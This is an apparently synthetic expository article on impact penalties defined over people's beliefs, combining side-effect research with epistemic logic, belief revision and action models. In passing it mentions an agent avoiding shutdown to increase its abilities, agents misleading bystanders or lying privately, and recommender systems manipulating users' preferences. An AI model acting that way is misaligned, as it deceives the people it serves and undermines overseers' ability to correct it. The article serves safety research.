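# Defining impact penalties over belief states with dynamic epistemic logic and belief revision

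## What an impact penalty is and what it would mean to apply one to beliefs

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent's actions move the world from some reference state. Researchers developed these penalties for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers use them to discourage side effects, which are harmful changes that the designer didn't ask for but the agent's objective allows. Nearly all of this work concerns physical changes, such as broken or displaced objects. But an agent that talks to people, or that people can watch, also changes what they believe. Logicians have exact tools for describing such changes, chiefly the theory of belief revision and dynamic epistemic logic, which models how events change knowledge and belief.

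### Side effects and the general form of the penalty

In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because they disturb a state that may already reflect what people want. One remedy they discussed was to penalise change to the environment in general, but this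 requires a definition of change. For example, a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a general form. At each time step *t* the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The baseline s′ₜ₊₁ is the state with which sₜ₊₁ is compared. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, and the designer sets the weight β.

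Weighting the penalty against the task reward lets the agent still do its job. Krakovna and colleagues contrasted the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Suppose that walking through the vase saves time worth 0.1 units of reward, that an omelette earns 10, and that the weighted penalty for breaking either the vase or the eggs is 1. The agent then walks round the vase but still makes the omelette. A hard constraint against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette too, however much anyone wanted it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) loosely interpret the weight as the designer's view of how badly the task reward might be wrong.

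The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The baseline might be the agent's starting state, the state that would have resulted had it never acted, or the state that would result if it did nothing at the present step, and each has its own problems. Krakovna and colleagues traced some bad incentives to the baseline and others to the measure, so fixing one does not fix the other. For instance, a crude measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

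Two measures for physical states avoid this. Relative reachability averages, over all possible states, how much harder each one is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced, penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue each of a set of other reward functions. These functions can be arbitrary. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated ones were enough to produce careful behaviour in small simulated grid worlds, although none of them defined a side effect.

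Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also counts gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that expects its operators to shut it down increases its own abilities by avoiding the shutdown, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize this. Anyone designing a penalty over beliefs must likewise decide whether a listener's gain in knowledge should count as impact, as a loss does.

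The approach has changed little in outline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes research on side effects as setting a baseline, often inaction, and penalising deviations from it. The two main measures do not transfer directly to beliefs, because both are defined by the agent's own future abilities. An agent could mislead a bystander, keep every option it had before, and so receive no penalty.

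In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add a world model to the baseline and the measure, which the agent uses to predict what its action will do. They also stress that every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so a usable measure has to pick out the changes that people care about. Both points carry over to beliefs. The world model would have to include how listeners take in what they see and hear, and the measure would have to ignore most of the small things that people learn from any event.

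### Epistemic side effects

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith named the problem in a 2022 workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, and described it more fully in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023). They define an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes in the knowledge or beliefs of agents, human or machine. It is an epistemic side effect if the acting system's objective did not explicitly specify it. Because they require knowledge to be true, a person can lose knowledge without changing their mind. If someone secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, the rest of the household still believes there is cake but no longer knows it.

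Klassen and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The cake is a case of *false belief*, which an AI system can also cause by passing on misinformation or by acting in a way that onlookers misread. A robot can cause *ignorance* by, say, moving objects to places where nobody knows to look for them. The third kind is the *unwanted true belief*. Some true beliefs are unwanted because they reveal private information, such as plans for a surprise party. Others cause harm when combined with a false belief the person already holds. In one of their examples, a man believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to go there if it were open. In fact it is open, but a pandemic makes it unsafe. If a virtual assistant truthfully tells him it is open, he may go there and catch the disease.

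Klassen and colleagues do not define in general what it takes for an objective to specify an effect explicitly, though they observe that the standard reward functions of reinforcement learning depend on the state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs. Under their definition, an epistemic side effect is not always bad, since false beliefs sometimes lead to better outcomes. Their remedy, which they tested in a simulated kitchen, rewards a robot according to how well a human can be expected to do afterwards. The human's beliefs affect the reward only through the choices they would lead to. As Klassen and colleagues acknowledge, the method therefore gives no direct way to penalise a false belief that does not leave the human worse off, and they suggest explicit models of belief as a topic for further research.

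### Why beliefs are harder to protect than vases

Harmful changes of belief are harder to predict and detect than a broken vase, which anyone in the room can see, because nobody can look inside a person's head and inspect the beliefs there, as McIlraith (2023) put it in a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*. A penalty on these changes therefore has to rely on a model of what people believe, and any error in the model becomes an error in the penalty.

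People also have beliefs about one another's beliefs. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman who emails a friend the date of a dinner. Once he has read the message, he knows the date and knows that she knows it, but she cannot tell whether he has read it. When she reads his reply, she knows that he knows, but he cannot tell whether she has read the reply. Each further email settles one level of knowledge about the other person's knowledge and leaves the next level open, whereas the state of a vase has no such levels. An agent can leave everyone's beliefs about the facts correct and still cause harm by giving people false beliefs about one another's beliefs, for example by letting one colleague think that another has not heard some news when she has.

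Almost any useful action changes some belief. Even breaking a vase in full view has a trivial epistemic side effect, since everybody present then knows that it is broken. For systems that answer questions, changing beliefs is often the whole point. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that this influence goes well beyond whether a user accepts an answer. The study's categories include beliefs that flip, strengthen or weaken, and cases in which people move away from the AI's position. A heavy penalty on all of these would teach an assistant to keep quiet. Making an omelette also requires some damage, but the intended damage is confined to a few eggs, whereas a single answer can change what the listener believes about the topic, the speaker and everyone else who heard it.

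Such a penalty does not require the AI system itself to have beliefs, and philosophers still dispute whether AI systems do. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that what matters for ethics and safety is the impact AI agents have through their interactions, whether or not they can form justified beliefs. The model needs to represent only the beliefs of the people and systems around the agent.

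### Belief states as possible worlds

Epistemic logic supplies that model. It describes what people believe by listing the ways things might be for all they can tell, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Suppose a fact p is true, but two people, Ana and Ben, have no information about it. Two possible worlds are enough to describe this: the actual world w, in which p is true, and a world v, in which p is false.

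Each person also has an *accessibility relation*, a set of arrows between worlds. An arrow for Ana from w to v means that if w is the actual world, Ana considers it possible that v is. Since neither Ana nor Ben can tell the two worlds apart, each of them has all four possible arrows:

- Worlds: w (p true, actual) and v (p false)
- Ana's arrows: w→w, w→v, v→w, v→v
- Ben's arrows: w→w, w→v, v→w, v→v

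A Kripke model consists of worlds, arrows between them, and a record of which facts hold at each world. A *pointed* Kripke model also marks one world as actual. It determines everything the modelled people believe about the facts and about one another, and we can call what it represents a "belief state".

The belief operator B turns a statement into a statement about someone's belief. The formula B_Ana p, "Ana believes p", is true at a world exactly when p is true at every world Ana's arrows lead to from there. From w, her arrows lead to both w and v, and p is false at v, so at w she does not believe p. She does not believe ¬p ("not p") either, because ¬p is false at w. The same holds for Ben.

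The definition also applies to statements about belief. Ben considers only w and v possible, and Ana is undecided about p at both, so Ben believes that Ana is undecided about p. For the same reason, Ana believes that Ben believes this, and so on indefinitely. The *modal depth* of a formula is the largest number of belief operators nested inside one another in it. A plain fact has depth zero, each belief operator adds one to the depth of the formula it applies to, and joining two formulas with "and" gives the greater of their depths. "Ana believes p and Ben believes p" therefore has depth one, while "Ana believes that Ben believes p" has depth two.

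Epistemic logic models both knowledge and belief with an accessibility relation, but places different conditions on the relation for each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), many authors use the system S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. These names are historical labels for lists of principles, and each principle corresponds to a condition on the relation.

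| Principle | Condition on the arrows | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent knows or believes is true | Every world has an arrow to itself | Yes | No |
| The agent never knows or believes a contradiction | Every world has an arrow to at least one world | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that knows or believes something knows or believes that it does | If x→y and y→z, then x→z | Yes | Yes |
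| An agent that does not know or believe something knows or believes that it does not | If x→y and x→z, then y→z | Yes | Yes |

The two sets of conditions differ only in the top row, but the difference matters for a penalty. In an S5 model nobody can be wrong, so a designer could use one to represent ignorance and unwanted knowledge but never a false belief. KD45 allows false beliefs. If Ben comes to believe ¬p, for example, his arrows are w→v and v→v. At the actual world, w, he considers only v possible, so he is mistaken. The starting model, in which nobody is wrong, meets both sets of conditions, so it can represent either knowledge or belief.

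Ben's mistake also changes what Ana believes, even if her own arrows stay the same. In the changed model, Ben believes ¬p at w and v, the only worlds Ana considers possible, so Ana believes that Ben believes ¬p. This result may be right if she watched someone mislead him, but it is wrong if someone misled him without her knowledge, and two worlds are then too few to describe what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case in which two people both know p, but one of them does not know that the other does. A model of this case needs three worlds, and p is true in two of them, which differ only in what somebody knows. No fixed finite number of worlds is enough for every such situation, so a model of an action must be able to add worlds as well as remove them.

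A penalty over beliefs would replace the physical states in the general formula with belief states. The agent would lose reward in proportion to the distance between the pointed Kripke model that results from its action and a baseline model. The question is whether the baseline and the distance can still be given workable definitions, and whether the resulting penalty tracks anything worth protecting.

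To answer that question, a designer must first decide which changes of belief should count, since penalizing all of them would discourage the agent from saying anything. The designer must then model the action. Public announcement logic covers true statements that everyone hears together, and action models extend this to events that some people miss or misread. Some listeners will already believe the opposite of what they hear. Modeling them requires an account of how a rational agent accepts information that contradicts its beliefs, which is the subject of AGM revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Once the model gives a resulting belief state, the designer can choose a baseline to compare it with and a measure of the distance between them. The agent must be able to compute the penalty while it plans. Finally, the designer must compare the model with real people, who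 may not revise their beliefs as the logic assumes and whose beliefs the agent can only estimate.

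## Deciding which changes of belief should be penalised

A penalty on belief change could apply to every change, only to new false beliefs, to the loss of true beliefs or of the means to find things out, or only to changes that make people's later decisions worse. Klassen and colleagues consider the question of when an AI system should avoid changing beliefs an open research problem. People can disagree about whether a change is good, and they even approve of some false beliefs, such as the ones parents give their children about the tooth fairy.

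### Penalising every change

The argument for penalising every change of belief, as for penalising every physical change, is that the designer doesn't have to list what to protect. The system also doesn't have to sort beliefs into good and bad ones, which it might do wrongly. Such a penalty also discourages revealing secrets, which a penalty on false beliefs often would not.

A penalty based on the size of a change can be misleading, because size is a poor guide to harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised according to the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a lot of harmless waste and another produces less waste, most of it toxic, the penalty is lower for the toxic one. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not help, because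 a high weight leads the system to shut the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. A penalty on changes of belief can have a similar effect. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that a shop is open and asks an assistant whether it is. The penalty is higher for a truthful "no", which changes her belief, than for a false "yes", which does not.

This penalty is closely related to a reward for keeping people's beliefs as they are. In work on social motivation in robots, Wang and colleagues (2020) considered several reward functions that depend on a model of a human's beliefs. Klassen and colleagues report that one of them encourages the agent "to keep the human's belief stable". In *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023) mention another, which rewards the agent for reducing the human's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues did not design these rewards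 for safety.

Klassen and colleagues object that stable beliefs may be undesirable when the world is changing. A robot that moves a man's keys keeps its full reward if it says nothing and loses some if it tells him where they are. Much of the world also changes on its own. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2024), a paper on planning with knowledge and beliefs, points out that a self-driving car in a busy city cannot assume that pedestrians stand still. A driver's belief about a pedestrian's location soon goes out of date, yet a stability reward would discourage the car from correcting it. The reward for reducing uncertainty would encourage the car to warn the driver, but it would also encourage the car to make the driver certain of something false.

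### Penalising false beliefs, losses or worse decisions

A penalty on new false beliefs lets a system answer most questions truthfully without being penalised. It also needs no theory of what people want, since the designer only has to compare their beliefs with the facts. It covers lies, but also false beliefs that arise when nobody has said anything false. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, someone tells a driver to turn right, and the driver wrongly infers that this person has checked for cyclists, turns, and kills one.

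In practice, though, the system can only compare people's beliefs with its own. In the planner from Klassen and colleagues' *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, a person has a misconception if the planning agent believes that a statement is false and that the person accepts it. If the agent is wrong about the statement, a penalty on misconceptions would discourage it from letting anyone learn the truth.

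A penalty on losses would protect what people already know and their ability to learn more. It resembles relative reachability, which counts only lost options. A woman whose password someone has changed doesn't know the new one, though she may not believe anything false about it. For physical side effects, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines harm by its effect on other agents' agency, and the ability to find things out is arguably part of agency.

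People's ability to find things out matters beyond any single fact. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes a possible future in which critical human review of AI agents becomes obsolete. People could lose that check on AI systems even if all their beliefs remained true. Klassen and colleagues worry about a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers. The app could leave them worse informed without telling them anything false. But a pointed Kripke model represents only what people believe, not what they could discover. To penalise an agent for making it harder for people to find things out, the designer would have to add the actions open to each person, such as opening a cupboard, and what each action would reveal.

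The argument for penalising only changes of belief that lead to worse decisions is that beliefs do most of their harm through what people do. Such a penalty lets a system ignore trivial changes of belief, and it also covers true beliefs that cause harm. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) takes this view of physical side effects, and quotes a remark by Amodei and colleagues that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

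This target requires the most information, because the designer has to know what people want and how they will act. It also does not penalise well-meant deception, since a lie that steers someone to a better choice makes no decision worse. A system may also change what people want, and they may then be satisfied with choices they would once have regretted. Klassen and colleagues cite research on recommender systems that could manipulate users' preferences, as well as their beliefs, to keep them engaged.

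### Four test cases

Four actions by a system help to tell the targets apart: truthfully answering a question, revealing a surprise party to the guest of honour, moving an object while its owner is away, and telling the man in the pandemic example that the mall is open. A designer would presumably want to penalise all of these except the first.

| Case | Every change | New false beliefs | Losses | Worse decisions |
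|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer | Penalty | Usually none | None | None if the answer helps |
| Surprise party revealed | Penalty | Only if the organisers don't find out | Only if the organisers don't find out | Usually none |
| Object moved secretly | None | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty if the owner needs it |
| True statement that leads to danger | Penalty | Penalty if inferences count | None | Penalty |

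Penalising every change of belief misses the moved object, because the owner's belief about its location becomes false without changing. For the party, the result depends on beliefs about beliefs. If the guest finds out about the party and the organisers don't realise, they falsely believe that she doesn't know. If the system reveals the party in front of everybody, nobody ends up with a false belief, but the surprise is still spoilt.

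In the mall case, the assistant's statement is true, but combined with what the man already believed, it leads him to conclude wrongly that it is safe to go. Whether a penalty on false beliefs applies depends on whether it covers what people infer as well as what they hear. Models built from possible worlds include such inferences automatically, because an agent in these models believes everything that follows from its beliefs. However, if the designer also gives credit for correcting errors, the credit for correcting the man's belief that the mall was closed may cancel out the penalty for his new false belief about safety.

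No single target gives the wanted result in all four cases, but a combination can. The designer could penalise new false beliefs, including inferred ones and beliefs about other people's beliefs, and give no credit for corrections. A separate penalty could protect anything the designer names as secret, such as the party. The drawback is that the system has to predict what people will infer, and it will lose reward for some truthful answers because the listener draws a wrong conclusion from them.

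### The kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues worked out a detailed system for the last target, worse decisions. In their setting, a robot acts and then a human acts, each with their own reward function. The robot can observe the whole environment, the human only part of it. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to how well the human can expect to do from then on.

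Predicting this requires the human's history as well as the final state of the environment. If the robot has moved the dishes to a new cupboard, a human who saw it do so will find them sooner than one who did not, although the kitchen is the same in both cases. Klassen and colleagues therefore use a *history-state value function*, V(h, s), which is the total reward the human can expect if the environment is in state s and the human has the history h of observations and actions. The history determines how the human behaves, and the state determines how the environment responds.

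The robot's new reward, r′, is

- α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) if sₜ₊₁ is not a terminal state, meaning one in which the robot's task ends
- α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)] if it is

Here r is the robot's original reward, α₁ sets how much that reward counts, and α₂ sets how much the human's prospects count. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. The robot doesn't know what the human wants, so E averages over the value functions the human might have, weighted by probability.

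With this reward, the robot gains by helping the human as well as by avoiding harm. To make it only avoid harm, Klassen and colleagues suggest replacing E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)] with

min(E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)], E[V(⟨⟩, s₀)])

where s₀ is the initial state, which serves as a baseline, and ⟨⟩ is an empty history. The robot then earns nothing extra for leaving the human better off than at the start.

A cap on the average still allows some harm. Suppose the human is equally likely to want either of two things, and the expected reward is −10 in both cases. If the robot changes these values to −4 and −16, the average is still −10 and the robot loses no reward. In their earlier method for physical side effects, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues cap each value function before averaging. The average is then −13, so the robot loses reward. They note that even with this version, the robot might do harm and then just enough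 good to make up for it.

Another problem with giving the extra reward only at the end is that the robot may do better by never finishing if the human's prospects are poor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that the best policy for their original reward always finishes if every step gives the robot a negative reward, there is no discounting, and some policy is certain to finish. The kitchen experiments use the same kind of setting, with a reward of −1 for each action and γ = 1.

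The kitchen is a small grid with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. The robot cooks a meal and leaves. The human needs to use the fridge and may also need something from a cupboard, but cannot see the robot's actions or the inside of a closed cupboard. Klassen and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the robot: their own method, the task reward alone, and a version of their method that assumes the human can observe everything.

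In experiments A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand cupboard. The robot needs both and can leave them in either cupboard afterwards. It considers the human equally likely to want the dishes or the utensils. Given only the task reward, it leaves everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. If it assumes the human can observe everything, it leaves everything in the right-hand cupboard, which is closer for someone who knows where to look. With the method of Klassen and colleagues, it puts each item back where the human expects it, at a cost to itself of 4.

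In experiment A, the human wants the dishes, and in B the utensils. In both, the human tries the other cupboard if the first search fails. Experiment C is like A, except that the human checks only one cupboard, and the robot does not know this. When the robot is given only the task reward, the human in C never finds the dishes and so cannot finish.

In experiment D, the floor is wet. The human cannot see this but can see a warning sign. If the robot took its shortest route, it would knock the sign over, and the human would then slip and lose 10. A robot that assumes the human can observe everything treats the sign as useless and knocks it over. With the new method, the robot goes round the sign, losing 2.

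Experiment E is about a harmful true belief. The right-hand cupboard contains expired food that the human doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food but doesn't realise it has expired. The human then spends 3 extra steps on it, eats it, and loses another 5 by falling ill. Only the new method makes the robot take the extra step of closing the door.

The table shows how much the robot's behaviour changed the human's reward. Zero is the best result in the table, and −∞ means the human could not finish.

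| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klassen and colleagues' method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task reward alone | −7 | 0 | −∞ | −10 | −8 |
| Assuming the human observes everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

These results depend on the weight given to the human's losses. If the robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard, the human loses 7 in A and nothing in B, or 3.5 on average. The robot loses 4 by putting things back, so with equal weights it would do better to leave everything there. Klassen and colleagues set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 4.01, so the human's average loss counts as about 14.

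They also wrote the human's possible policies by hand. The experiments therefore show that the reward leads to considerate behaviour when the robot has a suitable model of the human, but they do not show that a robot could learn such a model. In the workshop version of the paper, Klassen and colleagues suggest that the robot could build one by simulating the human under many possible reward functions. This assumes that the robot and the human have equivalent actions and that the robot knows what the human can observe. The robot does not tell the human anything in any of the five experiments, so they do not test how the method handles answers or secrets.

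### Adding explicit beliefs

The kitchen method considers beliefs only through their effect on the human's likely choices, so it cannot penalise a false belief in itself. Misleading the human about a cupboard they would never open would not change the robot's reward. Klassen and colleagues point out that the method also cannot easily handle a human whose goal is to learn something, such as where an object is, because achieving that goal would change the human's beliefs, not the kitchen.

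*Planning with Epistemic Preferences* represents beliefs explicitly. The designer gives the planner a goal and a set of weighted preferences, which are statements about beliefs that are desirable but not essential to make true. The best plan achieves the goal with the greatest total weight of satisfied preferences. Klassen and colleagues define four types of preference about an agent's attitude to a simple fact or its negation: that the agent believes it correctly ("truth"), believes it incorrectly ("misconception"), believes it whether or not it is true ("conscious"), or at least considers it possible ("oblivious"). A program can generate these preferences automatically, for example that everyone has correct beliefs about everything.

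The planner scores the final state without comparing it to a baseline, so a plan can score higher by informing people as well as by avoiding harm. In one test problem, eight agents, each with a secret, move around and make announcements that may be false. Without any preferences about beliefs, the planner needed 4 actions to reach the goal. With preferences for true beliefs, it produced a plan of 19 actions that satisfied 63 of the 64 preferences that could hold at once. When Klassen and colleagues replaced these with preferences for misconceptions, the planner found a plan of 16 actions that satisfied 51 of those preferences. To turn such a score into an impact penalty, a designer would have to penalise the agent for misconceptions and subtract those already in the baseline.

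More recent systems address parts of the problem. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, trained an agent to imagine itself in another's position. The agent smashes a vat to rescue a person trapped inside and otherwise tries to leave vats intact, but it is penalised for physical damage, not for changes of belief. *Beyond Static Assumptions* models beliefs explicitly, including beliefs about things that move by themselves, but uses them to reach goals rather than to limit impact.

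### Exempting what the task is meant to convey

A change of belief that the objective specifies is not a side effect, so the simplest exemption is to write the intended information as a formula, add it to the objective, and leave it out of the penalty. The formula should specify who is to receive the information. In one example from *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, an agent moves an object and prefers that Bob knows the new location but Alice does not.

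If the penalty covers every change of belief, exempting one formula is not enough. In the standard logic of belief, someone who comes to believe p also comes to believe that they believe it, along with everything that follows from p. At the other extreme, the designer could exempt everything that the new belief causes. Lindner and colleagues propose something similar for physical tasks. They would use a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to find the states that result from reaching the goal, and stop the agent from undoing them. For example, an agent that has saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt should not put it back on the belt to reduce its own impact.

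For beliefs, this exemption is too broad. It would cover the man's false conclusion that the mall is safe, because that conclusion results directly from the belief the assistant meant to give him. A middle course is to exempt the intended belief and whatever follows from it alone, but not conclusions that also depend on the listener's other beliefs. The man's conclusion depends on his earlier mistake, so it would still be penalised.

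The causal approach also works best for tasks with a clear goal. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward bit by bit, as a long conversation might. They suggest that a high penalty could prompt a system to ask the designer for feedback, which would help when it is unclear what information the task is meant to convey.

Even when the exemption is precise, how the agent should pass the information on depends on which other changes are penalised. Suppose its task is to tell Ana that p is true, so the penalty exempts B_Ana p. Ben is undecided about p and believes that Ana is undecided too. If the agent tells Ana in private, Ben's belief about her becomes false. If it announces p to both, their beliefs are all true, but Ben has learned something the task did not require. A penalty on new false beliefs therefore favours the announcement, while a penalty on every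 change favours the private message.

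## Modelling what an action does to beliefs with announcements and action models

To choose between telling Ana p in private and announcing it to her and Ben together, the agent has to predict the belief state each action would produce. Dynamic epistemic logic treats an action as an operation that turns one pointed Kripke model into another.

### Public announcements

In public announcement logic, announcing a formula φ deletes every world where φ is false and all arrows to and from those worlds. The remaining worlds keep their facts, and the arrows between them stay the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) explains, this assumes that the announcement is true and that everybody trusts it completely. Everyone must also hear it and know that the others hear it. The model includes the audience but not the speaker.

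Suppose Ana and Ben are undecided about p when someone announces it. The announcement deletes v, where p is false, and leaves w with an arrow to itself for each of them. Each now believes p, believes that the other believes p, and so on at every modal depth, which logicians call *common knowledge*. Unlike the emails about the dinner date, a public announcement of a plain fact establishes all these levels of belief at once.

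The notation [!φ]ψ means "if φ is true, then ψ is true after the announcement of φ". One rule connects what Ana will believe after an announcement with what she believes now:

[!φ]B_Ana ψ ↔ (φ → B_Ana [!φ]ψ)

In words, if φ is true, Ana will believe ψ after the announcement exactly when she already believes that ψ would be true after it. For example, a plain fact p stays true when someone announces it, so [!p]p holds at every world. Ana therefore believes [!p]p, so by the rule she will believe p after the announcement. With similar rules for "not" and "and", a designer can rewrite any formula that doesn't mention common knowledge from one about the state after an announcement to one about the present state. Before making an announcement, an agent could therefore check what it would lead people to believe.

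### Sentences that change their truth value

Some true sentences become false when somebody announces them. In an example from *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012), Ann tells Bob, "There is a butterfly on your head and you don't know it." Bob then knows about the butterfly, so the second half of the sentence becomes false. Logicians call sentences of this form Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore.

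The Moore sentence about Ana is p ∧ ¬B_Ana p, or "p, and Ana does not believe p". In the starting model it is true at w and false at v, so announcing it deletes v, just as announcing p does. Both announcements lead to the same belief state, in which nobody has a false belief, p is true, and the Moore sentence is false. If a designer penalised the agent for any announcement that was false afterwards, the agent would lose reward for announcing the Moore sentence but not for announcing p, although both have the same effect on Ana and Ben.

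Announcing a false statement can also make it true. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) models false statements by deleting arrows instead of worlds, since deleting worlds would remove the actual one. Each listener loses the arrows to worlds where the statement is false. Suppose v is the actual world, so p is false, and someone tells Ana, "Either p is true or you believe it." Neither half is true at v, so Ana loses her arrow from v to itself. Her only other arrow from v leads to w, where p is true, so she now believes p. Her belief is false, but it makes the sentence true. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) calls a formula a "true lie" if announcing it when it is false always makes it true.

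A designer therefore has to calculate the penalty from the resulting belief state rather than from the announced sentence. If the agent has to convey a sentence φ, the designer might exempt B_Ana φ from the penalty, but this works only if Ana can believe φ. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which an announcement can succeed: the sentence is still true afterwards, or the listeners believe it afterwards. A Moore sentence about Ana fails in both senses.

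Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proved that a single person whose beliefs meet the KD45 or S5 conditions is unable to believe φ if and only if φ is equivalent to "φ, and this person does not believe φ". No belief state satisfies B_Ana (p ∧ ¬B_Ana p), so exempting that formula has no effect. The designer should instead exempt B_Ana p, the belief that the sentence produces.

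### Action models and product update

Public announcements cannot represent deception. If every world has an arrow to itself, as in the starting model, then deleting some worlds leaves the others with theirs, and nobody acquires a false belief. Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced action models in a 1998 conference paper, and Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022), in *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, give the full technical account. Their central idea is that people can be uncertain about what is happening in the same way as they are uncertain about what is true. An action model consists of:

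- a set of possible events, one of which actually occurs
- arrows between events for each person, where an arrow for Ben from e to f means that if e occurs, Ben considers it possible that f is occurring
- a *precondition* pre(e) for each event e, which is a formula that must be true for e to occur
- a *postcondition* post(e, p) for each event e and fact p, which is a formula whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of p after it

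Postconditions were added to action models later. If an event e doesn't change p, post(e, p) is p. In the light-switch example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, q means that the light is on. Flipping the switch reverses the truth value of q, so its postcondition for q is ¬q.

*Product update* combines a belief state with an action model to give the new belief state:

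- Its worlds are the pairs (x, e) in which x is an old world, e is an event, and pre(e) is true at x.
- A person has an arrow from (x, e) to (y, f) exactly when they have an arrow from x to y in the old belief state and an arrow from e to f in the action model.
- A fact p is true at (x, e) exactly when post(e, p) was true at x.
- The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the event that actually occurs.

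A public announcement of p is an action model with only one event, which has precondition p and an arrow to itself for each person. Private announcements require a more complex model. Baltag and colleagues proved that a logical language with private announcements can express things that a language with only public ones cannot.

### Four actions and their results

Four actions that the agent could take in the starting model show how this works. The agent is not in the model, and none of the four actions changes any facts.

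If the agent stays silent, the action model has a single event n, "nothing happens", with a precondition that is always true. Everyone knows that n is occurring. The update pairs both old worlds with n and keeps all the arrows, so the result is a copy of the starting model. (Sometimes silence does tell people something, which matters for the choice of baseline.)

If the agent announces p publicly, the update gives the one-world model described above.

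If the agent sends Ana a private message that p is true and Ben does not notice, there are two events. The message m actually occurs and has the precondition p, while n is again "nothing happens". Ana can tell the two apart, so her arrows are m→m and n→n. Ben thinks that nothing is happening in either case, so his are m→n and n→n. Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, work through the same example. The result is:

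- Worlds: (w, m) (p true, actual), (w, n) (p true) and (v, n) (p false)
- Ana's arrows: (w, m)→(w, m), and all four possible arrows within the pair (w, n) and (v, n)
- Ben's arrows: (w, m)→(w, n), (w, m)→(v, n), and all four possible arrows within the pair (w, n) and (v, n)

The message could not have occurred at v, where p is false, so there is no world (v, m). The two worlds that contain n form a copy of the starting model.

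If the agent privately lies to Ben that p is false and Ana does not notice, the action model needs three events. The lie l actually occurs and has the precondition p, since it is a lie only if p is true. Ben takes it for a truthful message t, which has the precondition ¬p. Ana thinks that nothing is happening. Ben's arrows are therefore l→t, t→t and n→n, and Ana's are l→n, t→n and n→n. The result is:

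- Worlds: (w, l) (p true, actual), (v, t) (p false), (w, n) (p true) and (v, n) (p false)
- Ana's arrows: from each of the four worlds to both (w, n) and (v, n)
- Ben's arrows: (w, l)→(v, t), (v, t)→(v, t), and all four possible arrows within the pair (w, n) and (v, n)

The table shows which of eight formulas are true at the actual world after each action.

| Formula | Silence | Public announcement of p | Private message to Ana | Private lie to Ben |
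|---|---|---|---|---|
| B_Ana p | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B_Ben p | No | Yes | No | No |
| B_Ana ¬p | No | No | No | No |
| B_Ben ¬p | No | No | No | Yes |
| B_Ana B_Ben p | No | Yes | No | No |
| B_Ben B_Ana p | No | Yes | No | No |
| B_Ana B_Ben ¬p | No | No | No | No |
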